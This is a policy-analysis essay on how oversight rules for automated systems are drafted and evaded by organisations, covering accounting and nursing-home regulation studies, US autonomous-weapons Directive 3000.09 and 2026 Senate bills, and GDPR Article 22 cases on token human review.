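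For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002), Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley asked 253 auditors to recall clients' attempts to manage earnings, which means choosing transactions or accounting treatments to make profits look the way managers want. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers tended to structure transactions to fit precise accounting standards, much as the orphan subsidiary fitted the Companies Act. When a standard was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction alone and rely on a favourable judgment about how to report it. Auditors were less likely to make clients correct these two kinds of attempt than others.

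So managers could exploit each kind of wording, and auditors found it hard to object in either case. We can't tell from the survey which kind leads to less manipulation overall, because auditors could only report the attempts they had noticed and remembered.

Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis tested the question more directly in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011). In two experiments, chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. Those who applied a less precise standard reported less aggressively, and agreed with one another more, than those who applied a more precise one. A strong audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its accounts, made the officers less aggressive only under the more precise standard.

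These experiments seem to conflict with the research on employment discrimination. Vague wording made the financial officers more cautious, but it let employers decide for themselves what counted as compliance. This may be because the two groups expected different levels of scrutiny. A financial officer who stretches an open standard has to worry that an auditor, regulator or court will later reject the result, and can't cite an exact threshold as a defence. Employers in the discrimination cases often faced judges who accepted a policy without checking how it worked.

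Most organisations that use AI are probably closer to the employers. Trained auditors check accounts every year, and their profession has argued for decades about what counts as an honest report. Nobody routinely audits whether a lender's analysts read the files, and there is much less agreement about what good oversight looks like. A company that expected no one to question its decision would have little reason to be careful. The experiments also involved hypothetical decisions, so they are at best weak evidence that a vague oversight clause would make a company careful.

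### Thirty-one standards or five hundred rules

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that nursing home inspectors did not enforce exact rules more consistently than open standards. They had expected more consistent enforcement, which is one argument for exact rules.

After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required homes to provide a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed the standards as motherhood statements, and the two researchers at first agreed. American officials, by contrast, had kept splitting broad requirements into narrower ones, because nursing-home operators complained that vague requirements led to unfair ratings and consumer groups complained that nobody could enforce them. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements. With state rules included,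 most American inspectors had over a thousand to check.

To measure consistency in Australia, the researchers had one of two experienced nurses rate each of 50 homes at the same time as the official inspection team, without discussing the standards with the team. Before comparing notes, the nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes. The correlation between their total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

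The American results looked much worse. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams inspected the same 20 homes about a month apart and cited 437 faults at the two lower levels of seriousness, but only 8 per cent of these appeared on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, where the visits were a day apart, the second team cited only 25 per cent of the regulations that the first team had cited. The best result came from New York and Massachusetts, where two teams were in the homes at the same time and 58 per cent of the faults appeared on both lists.

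Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries to find out why. American inspectors couldn't remember hundreds of requirements, so they decided what was wrong with a home and then looked for a rule that covered it. They might cite one breach or several for the same problem, depending on how hard they looked and how severe they wanted to be. They forgot some requirements altogether. One team rated all of a home's dietary requirements as "met" because the food problems looked so serious that it wanted a dietician to deal with them two weeks later. The long list therefore increased the discretion that its writers had meant to reduce.

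Detailed procedures also helped managers prepare for inspections. An American administrator told the researchers, "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance." For example, if inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, a manager could have sleeping residents wheeled into the room.

The statistics are weaker evidence than this fieldwork because the comparison depends heavily on how agreement is counted. The Australian figures count every rating, including those where both sides found nothing wrong, while the American figures count only the faults that somebody cited. If the Wisconsin teams had each checked 500 requirements in 20 homes, they would have made 10,000 pairs of ratings and disagreed on about 400. Their agreement would have been around 96 per cent by the Australian method. That figure would make the American system look more reliable than it was, because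 inspectors ticked many requirements as "met" without thinking about them.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly anticipate this objection. In Australia, fewer than half of the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes. The Braithwaites also acknowledge that the studies were small and flawed, that a long list of standards creates more ways to cite a problem under the wrong heading, and that their hypothesis "may simply not be true".

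Inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong. American inspectors had to check systematically for medication errors and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more. Australian inspectors had no such procedure and consistently missed these errors. They also relied on interviews and paperwork to judge whether residents controlled their own money. Two inspectors using this method would usually agree, but a full audit might have revealed theft that both had missed.

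This is probably the most useful finding for AI oversight. Two inspectors who interview a lender's analysts and read its policies may well agree that the oversight is meaningful, even if the analysts miss most wrongful refusals. A seeded-error test is closer to the American medicine check because it follows an exact procedure and measures mistakes directly. A few broad standards could make an inspector think about the whole system, but at least one precise measurement would still be needed to find errors that nobody mentions in an interview.

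The Australian method also depended on conditions that AI regulators often lack. Inspectors discussed every standard as a team and explained their ratings to the home's managers. About 93 per cent of the directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Inspectors also talked to residents, who could describe how the staff treated them. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, usually does not know whether a person read the file, and a regulator that only receives an annual report cannot question the people involved.

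### Principles that bind, with rules as examples

John Braithwaite later proposed combining the two forms. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argued that rules provide more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and no large economic interests are involved. When the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, he thought principles would provide more certainty, because powerful companies would exploit the gaps in any set of rules. He thought the best arrangement for these cases was a binding principle supported by non-exhaustive rules that show how it applies to common situations. Following the rules would not excuse someone who violated the principle.

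An oversight clause of this kind might read:

"The lender must ensure that loan officers find and correct wrongful refusals. Among other things, a loan officer must read the applicant's file before the lender sends a refusal. Taking this step does not by itself prove that the lender has complied."

The officer who opens fifty files at once would now breach the clause, even if a court accepted that opening a file counted as reading it, because nobody had looked for wrongful refusals. An honest lender would still have one definite step to follow, and the drafter could add examples as the technology changed without rewriting the principle.

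A lender could take every listed step and still break the law. This removes much of the certainty that makes rules attractive, and it would be especially unfair if the penalty were criminal. A drafter could limit the harshest penalties to breaches of the listed steps, and use moderate fines or orders to improve for breaches of the principle alone.

Combining specific rules with an overriding principle can also fail if nobody uses the principle, as happened in British accounting. Company law required accounts to give a "true and fair view", and directors had to depart from a specific rule if following it would prevent this. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, created in 1991 to enforce these requirements, said it would use the principle against creative compliance. Ten years later, McBarnet reported that it had never done so. The panel had tended to make companies follow the specific rules,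 even where there was strong opinion that the result was not true and fair. Its chairman called its powers "draconian", and regulators worried that losing in court would encourage more avoidance.

Principles can also gradually turn back into rules. One British accounting standard required companies to report the substance of their transactions and not just the legal form. Companies demanded guidance, which led to detailed examples that some then treated as a new set of rules. Court judgments in tax law had the same effect. In the *Ramsay* case, British judges refused to accept an artificial loss created by a circle of transactions that had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Tax advisers then began designing schemes that lasted longer and had a business purpose, which they recorded in the minutes.

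A lender could do much the same with the clause above. It could add a box for reasons after a court criticised another lender whose officers never wrote down why they agreed with the system, then let its own staff paste in a standard sentence. To stop this, the regulator would have to keep applying the principle and checking whether officers were finding wrongful refusals, even when every box contained a reason.

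Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues recommended a similar sequence for the most advanced AI models in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They argued that governments should start with high-level principles, because knowledge about the risks is still changing, and should probably move towards more specific rules over time. They also wanted regulators to monitor developers' compliance closely and urgently build up their own expertise. Without that expertise, a regulator would struggle to reject a developer's account of what a principle requires, and any later rules might largely describe what developers were already doing.

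## What has "appropriate levels of human judgment" required of the US military?

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement has come with tests, training and approval by senior officials. But neither the 2012 text nor the 2023 text sets a minimum, such as requiring a person to confirm each target or giving that person a certain amount of time to decide.

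In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive, and several senators proposed putting firmer requirements into law. Some of the proposed clauses would be hard to satisfy with paperwork alone, but others are weaker than they look.

### What designers and operators have to do

The main clause imposes a capability duty, because it concerns what the weapon's design allows. The directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon could meet all of these requirements even if its operator was not paying attention.

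Two other clauses govern how people act. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons "will do so with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". Both clauses use the same open-ended word, "appropriate". The glossary defines "fielding" and "operating state" but not "appropriate levels".

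The most definite requirement is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for radar vehicles for one hour. After the hour, the drone can't continue searching without further input from an operator. The commander exercised judgment before the launch by choosing the square and the hour. But the directive doesn't limit that choice, so a commander could also intend a search of a much larger area for two days.

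Design duties may matter more for weapons than for office software. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as a system becomes more autonomous. A loan officer can open a file that the software ignored, but a drone operator whose radio link is broken can do only what the designers provided for.

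### From "shall" to "will"

The Department of Defense changed "shall be designed to allow" in its 2012 text to "will be designed to allow" in 2023. This might look like a weaker requirement, since the Supreme Court in *Norton* refused to enforce a plan stating that an area "will be monitored".

The rest of the directive suggests that the change was stylistic. The 2012 version already mixed its verbs. Weapons "will go through" rigorous testing, their controls "shall" be understandable, and people "must" use them with appropriate care. The 2023 version uses "will" for all three and never uses "shall". It also describes officials' duties in the present tense, so an under secretary who "shall" provide policy oversight in 2012 "provides" it in 2023. It would be strange to read that as making the job optional. The revision keeps "must" for senior approval and strengthens the verb for legal reviews,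 which "should ensure consistency" with the law in 2012 but "must address consistency" with it in 2023.

The directive is also an order from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the rest of the department. An officer who ignored a provision worded with "will" would be disobeying department policy, however a court might interpret the word.

### What the 2023 revision did change

Several other changes had more effect than the new verb.

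| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area and other constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Waiver of senior review | Cannot remove the legal review | No exception for the legal review |
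| Exemptions from senior review | Include supervised defence of crewed platforms and installations | Also include supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

"Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic standard than "ensure", because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. But somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. In the 2023 glossary, minimising failures similarly means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department itself decides which level is acceptable, whereas a British employer who relied on "reasonably practicable" would have to prove to a court that further precautions were grossly disproportionate.

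The 2012 rule on lost communications was unusually clear. A tester could cut the radio link and watch whether the weapon picked a target that no operator had selected. The rule has since been removed, but a weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and generally need senior review. Officials can approve such a weapon under that review, whereas the old rule prohibited the design.

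The waiver for urgent military need also became easier to request. The 2012 directive listed three officials, joined by "and", who could request one. Since 2023, any one of four officials can do so. The clause sets no expiry date for a waiver. A waiver can now cover every requirement in the review section, including the legal review, though a separate paragraph still requires the military departments to ensure that their weapons receive legal reviews.

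### What testing and senior review add

The directive sets fairly demanding rules for testing the machine. Testers must examine it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and check that its software can resist cyberattacks. If it uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Changes made after the first round of operational testing must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure critical safety features still work.

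The directive is much less specific about testing the operator. The demonstration that senior officials must verify before fielding could fill this gap. One good way to run it would be to give trained operators 200 simulated engagements, have the weapon choose a wrong target in 20 of them, and count how many of those 20 the operators stop in time. The directive permits such a test but doesn't require it, and it sets no passing score. A demonstration in which an operator pressed the stop button once, knowing in advance that the moment was coming, might be enough to satisfy the directive.

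At each of the two senior reviews, three officials must verify seven things. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This rule makes sense for a weapon whose software changes often, but it only works if whoever manages the weapon recognises that an update is substantial and submits it for review.

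Department guidance must require documentation of any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. The record is only paperwork, but an inspector could use it to compare the weapon's stated use with what the unit actually does.

The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that recommends targets to a planning staff, but isn't part of any weapon, could therefore fall outside it, even if the staff accept nearly every recommendation.

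### One phrase for many weapons

In a 2018 paper for a UN meeting, the US government defended the phrase by arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's primer on the subject adds that judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon and can mean broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

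Some weapons leave far less time for human judgment than others, which is a good argument against a single detailed rule. If twelve missiles were due to reach a ship within thirty seconds, a sailor who had to approve each shot would probably lose the ship. A drone that circles near a town for an hour leaves time for a person to look at every target. A rule strict enough for the drone would make the ship's defences useless.

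Human Rights Watch has criticised the directive for not defining "appropriate levels of human judgment". The group campaigns for a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but "meaningful" is also open to interpretation, so replacing "appropriate" with it would not by itself make clear what an operator should do.

The government's argument is a good reason to vary the level of judgment, but it doesn't justify having no minimum for any kind of weapon. The directive already sorts weapons into categories to determine which ones need senior review. Similar categories could set minimums, for example by requiring an operator to confirm each target when a weapon attacks people and has a working radio link. The weapon used by the sailor defending the ship would be in a different category.

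### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed by the end of September. An update can keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change a great deal, as the 2023 revision did when it removed the rule on lost communications. By law, the Secretary of Defense must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. A revision could also affect private agreements that depend on department policy, such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

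One reason to put the directive's requirements into law is that a statute would be harder to rewrite than a directive. Tsotniashvili, another expert quoted by Small Wars Journal, called this step necessary but insufficient. He wanted more specific requirements, so that oversight would be "meaningful rather than ceremonial", and warned that a law without ways to hold people accountable might preserve only the appearance of human control.

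### Kelly's bill: a strict certificate with a loose definition

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in an attack and take manual control if an enemy jams the system. But the Secretary of Defense would have to ensure these features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the bill requires each one only "when appropriate given system design".

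The second qualifier is more damaging. Suppose a company builds an attack drone with no radio, so that an enemy has no signal to jam. Nobody can supervise the drone in flight, and the company can argue that supervision isn't appropriate given its design. The company has reduced its duty by choosing that design, just as the lender made individual review impracticable by hiring only two analysts. A better qualifier would make the department prove that a version with a radio could not do the job.

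"To the maximum extent practicable" also applies to every design requirement in the list, including the last, that the weapon operate consistently with US and international law. Read literally, the bill would require lawful operation only as far as practicable. This is probably a drafting slip, since the law of war would still apply independently of the bill. Moving that requirement out of the list could fix it.

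Kelly's bill is much stricter about fielding. The department could not field a weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, certified it. This requires a specific act by a named official before a specific event, the kind of action the plaintiffs in *Norton* could not identify. Because the requirement covers any weapon "capable" of operating this way, a unit could not avoid certification merely by promising to supervise the weapon.

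However, the director would have to certify that the weapon allows "ultimate human responsibility", and the definition of that term repeats "when appropriate given system design". This qualifier might limit only the guarantee of human responsibility, or also the ability to supervise and stop the weapon. If it limits both, the director could certify the drone with no radio.

The other half of the certificate is harder to satisfy with documents. The weapon would have to pass tests for secure, safe and reliable operation, and pass them again after any significant software update or change in its operating environment. A separate team would have to attack the system with jamming and false signals. The director would have to publish testing standards within 18 months of enactment, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The director could turn such a benchmark into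 a performance duty by setting a minimum share of wrong attacks that operators had to stop, but the bill doesn't expressly make a weapon's certificate depend on meeting the benchmark.

All of this would require staff and money. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office might certify weapons more slowly or examine each one less carefully.

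### Schiff's bill: an accountable commander and a rule for lost contact

Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), followed on 8 June. It calls for capabilities and interfaces that "require" a designated commander to exercise discretion, judgment and control, rather than merely allowing the commander to do so. If engineers took this seriously, the weapon would not fire until the commander had made a decision.

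The bill would make this commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. This addresses the worry that blame will fall on a junior operator with little control over the system. A senior officer can demand more staff, slow the pace of operations or refuse to use an unreliable weapon.

But the bill may give this role to someone too senior. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command who has operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this could be a general responsible for thousands of weapons across a region. The general could not examine every attack and would probably approve whole classes of them in advance. That might be a careful decision about where and when to use a weapon, or it might resemble Cigna's doctors signing denials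 in batches. The bill would be clearer if it named the most senior officer who could review the particular attack.

Schiff's bill also restores the rule on lost communications and extends it to fully autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If contact fails, the weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, if an operator sends a drone against a particular column of tanks and the radio link then fails, the drone may still attack that column but must not attack another one it finds.

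This rule is easy to test and needs no agreement about what "appropriate" means. Its military disadvantage is that an enemy could protect new targets by jamming the drone. The bill also adds "general classes or specific types of targets" to what a weapon must not choose by itself, presumably to make the rule stricter, but this may create a loophole. A department that wanted more freedom could argue that an operator who selected "tanks" before launch had selected every tank the drone might encounter. Keeping the 2012 wording, which mentioned only individual targets and specific groups, would avoid this argument.

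Schiff's bill would close one of the directive's gaps by exempting semi-autonomous weapons only if they lack the "capability" to work autonomously, whereas the directive's exemption depends on intended use. A weapon whose software allows full autonomy would therefore need review, even if current doctrine forbids using that mode. Supervised defensive weapons would also lose their exemption if their engagement zone included a densely populated area.

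The bill is surprisingly weak on testing operators. Under the bill, testing "shall include" the AI's robustness and how quickly engineers can reprogram it, but only "may include" how operators respond, whether they have enough time to exercise judgment, and whether they can reject the system's recommendations. The department could therefore comply by testing the software thoroughly without ever testing whether an operator has time to disagree with it. Changing this "may" to "shall" would probably do more for human judgment than several of the bill's longer clauses.

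### The committee's bill: two levels with nothing to do at either

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own version into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The committee reported that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. It addresses autonomous weapons mainly in section 1647, and a separate section deals with human oversight of force. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added substantial parts of Kelly's.

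Section 1647 improves on the directive in one important way, by regulating what people do. The Secretary of Defense would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. A design that merely made judgment possible would not be enough.

The section then defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by risk. Level 1 means that a weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to act as designed, and Level 2 means that the risk is moderate to high. These levels describe how dangerous the weapon is, but the definition doesn't include what a person must do at either level. An official could complete the exercise by recording a weapon as Level 2, without assigning anyone a task.

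A useful definition would set a duty for each level. At Level 2, for example, an operator might have to confirm each target, unless the department had shown that waiting for confirmation would expose its forces to an incoming attack.

The section also copies Kelly's qualifiers. Operators must be able to stop an attack "at all stages during mission execution", but again only "when appropriate given system design". The company that built the drone without a radio could again argue that the drone's design exempts it from the requirement.

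The committee weakened some of the wording it took from Coons and Reed. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), required "continuous and rigorous human oversight", which the committee changed to "appropriate human oversight". "Rigorous" would have been open to argument, but "continuous" was fairly easy to check, because an inspector could ask who was watching the weapon at any given hour.

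Coons and Reed had also included an exemption for weapons that nobody supervised continuously. The Secretary would have had to review such a weapon, determine that it was safer and more reliable for its intended use than alternatives under continuous human supervision, and notify Congress's defence committees. The exemption would have applied only if no committee objected within 30 days. The power to object might not have survived a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Still, the exemption would have made the department justify removing continuous human supervision, which is more demanding than letting it decide how much oversight is appropriate. The committee replaced this exemption with one for weapons that home in on a target an operator has individually designated.

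Other exemptions in the committee's bill go further than the directive's. The directive lets supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks skip its senior review, but their designs must still allow appropriate judgment. Section 1647 would exempt these weapons from its general policy, conduct duty and review, but not from its separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The section also exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", wording that matches the directive's list of exclusions. This exemption fits badly with the rest of the section, which sets risk levels for AI that handles protected medical data. A drafter who copies an exemption from an older text needs to check what the new text is supposed to cover.

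The directive requires approval from three senior officials, while section 1647 would let one under secretary, or someone else chosen by the Secretary, verify a weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But each verification would expire after three years, a time limit the directive's approvals don't have, and older weapons would need a new verification.

| Question | 2023 directive | Kelly | Schiff | Committee, section 1647 |
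|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the design do? | Allow appropriate judgment | Allow supervision and intervention, with two qualifiers | Require a commander's judgment | Allow supervision and intervention, with two qualifiers |
| Who decides before fielding? | Three senior officials | The test director | Three senior officials | One under secretary or a designee |
| What if communications fail? | No specific rule | Manual control, with two qualifiers | No new targets | Manual control, with two qualifiers |
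| How does the text deal with operators' skill? | Certified training | Proficiency assessments and published benchmarks | Optional tests of their responses | Proficiency assessments |

To combine the best parts, Congress could take Kelly's ban on fielding without a certificate, Schiff's rule on lost communications and the committee's duty to exercise judgment. It would also have to delete "when appropriate given system design", or the certificate would still depend on the weapon designer's choices.

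### The bill's progress through Congress

The defence bill met opposition for reasons unrelated to these clauses. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate.

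The House and Senate had apparently not agreed on a final text by 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. The wording of section 1647 is therefore what the committee proposed in June, and negotiators could change or remove any of it before a final vote.

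Representative Don Beyer proposed another formula in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would subject these weapons to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". This shifts attention from the operator's judgment to who answers for the result, but it keeps "appropriate", the open-ended term that has caused most of the trouble.

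### "Context-appropriate" judgment at the UN

Diplomats in Geneva have had a similar argument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A draft they were negotiating in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. They were preparing it for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, where any agreement would need consensus.

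The phrase combines "judgement", which is close to the American wording, with "control", the word that many supporters of a new treaty prefer. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, much as "appropriate levels" does, so a government could justify doing very little by saying that its context required no more.

The draft was more useful where it listed measures states could take, such as limiting the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. Another government could ask what those limits were for a particular weapon, and investigators could later compare them with where the weapon had struck. But like the directive, the draft set no maximum for the area or period a commander may choose.

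## When does adding a human take a decision outside the law?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". It does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation that wants to avoid it has a reason to add a reviewer. Many of the policies Green collected use the same condition and create much the same incentive.

A token reviewer can do more damage under a law that covers only fully automated decisions than under one that requires human review. A California doctor who denies care without considering the patient's circumstances violates SB 1120. But if a court accepted an equally cursory sign-off as human involvement under Article 22, the decision would fall outside that article and its duties.

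The trigger has a sensible purpose. People need less protection from a machine when a competent person has considered their case, and an organisation that pays for proper review can fairly expect some benefit in return. But it is difficult to stop organisations from getting the same benefit by using a token reviewer.

### What a token reviewer saves

Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications a day. Its software recommends interviewing 100 applicants and rejecting 300, and one recruiter approves all 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. The recruiter averages 72 seconds per application but spends four minutes on each applicant recommended for an interview. This leaves 80 minutes for the 300 rejections, or 16 seconds each.

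If Article 22 applies, the employer can make solely automated decisions only where they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. We assume that the contract or consent exception is available, 5 per cent of rejected applicants ask for a human review, and each review takes 20 minutes.

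| How the employer handles the 300 rejections | Staff time each day |
|---|---|
| The recruiter approves each one in 16 seconds | 80 minutes |
| The software rejects applicants, and staff review the 15 who ask | 5 hours |
| A recruiter reads every application for four minutes | 20 hours |

If the 16-second approval takes the decision outside Article 22, it is the cheapest option and also the worst for rejected applicants, who get neither a proper review nor a right to ask for one. An openly automated decision with a right of review would serve them better than a human who only appears to have decided.

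### When a credit score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said the lenders made the actual decisions.

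This division of work could leave a borrower without an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit score can itself be the decision. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA calculated this automatically, and the result significantly affected OQ because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is an automated decision, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

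The Court said that treating the score as mere preparation could let businesses circumvent Article 22. It also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, since the exceptions remained available.

SCHUFA's usefulness against token reviewers depends heavily on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank that lent to a third of its low-scoring applicants could argue that the score did not determine the result, whether it reached that figure through careful review or by approving some applicants at random.

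It is also less certain how the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision. The Court was worried about a gap between several parties, which does not arise when an employer runs its own software. But if the same reasoning does apply, the ruling would count against the employer in the example, because its recruiter accepts all 300 recommended rejections.

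### Uber's symbolic reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with token review more directly in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them significant income. There had been no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told them the decisions were final.

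The lower court had accepted Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the software's decisions, but the appeal court disagreed. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, reports that the appeal court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated and Article 22 applied. In related cases, the court took the same view of several other automated processes at Uber and its competitor Ola, including assigning rides and calculating prices.

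This is the better precedent against the 16-second approval because the court examined what the reviewers contributed, not just whether there were any. But it is a Dutch judgment, so courts in other EU countries do not have to follow it. It also leaves open how much a reviewer must do for the involvement to be more than symbolic.

The appeal court rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding the information drivers needed to understand the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that a further ruling in October 2023 found Uber had failed to comply.

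The CJEU returned to automated credit checks in February 2025, in a case involving the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court did not define how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, though its ruling arguably gave organisations another reason to want their decisions outside it.

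A rejected job applicant would struggle to use any of these rulings. The rejection email may say that the recruitment team considered the application carefully, and the applicant has no way of knowing about the 16 seconds.

### Britain requires "meaningful" involvement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

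The Act also made it easier to automate decisions lawfully. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. The change weakens protection in one respect, but it reduces the incentive to appoint a token reviewer, because an employer that admits to automating its rejections usually has to provide these safeguards rather than stop.

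"Meaningful" is an open term, so much depends on how the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reads it. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
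- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as such involvement either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

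The ICO has found employers who behave much like the one in the example. In March 2026 it published a report after engaging with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most thought their software only supported human decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, says the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Hiring managers seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

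In one of the report's case studies, a manager uses software that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. On this view, the recruiter in the example is meaningfully involved in up to 100 decisions a day but not in the other 300, and the employer must provide the safeguards to those 300 applicants.

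Judging each decision separately prevents an average from hiding rushed reviews. Otherwise, an employer could truthfully report that its recruiter spends an average of over a minute on each application, even though some applicants got 16 seconds.

A recruiter who spent 72 seconds on everyone would be harder to judge. That might be enough for three short answers on a form, but it wouldn't be enough for a long CV and a recorded interview. The draft sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and an employer might try to satisfy the request for records with a log of 400 clicks. The ICO's criteria are also not final law. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a later statutory code.

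The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a described kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to declare that a review based only on a score does not count as meaningful involvement, or that a quick signature does.

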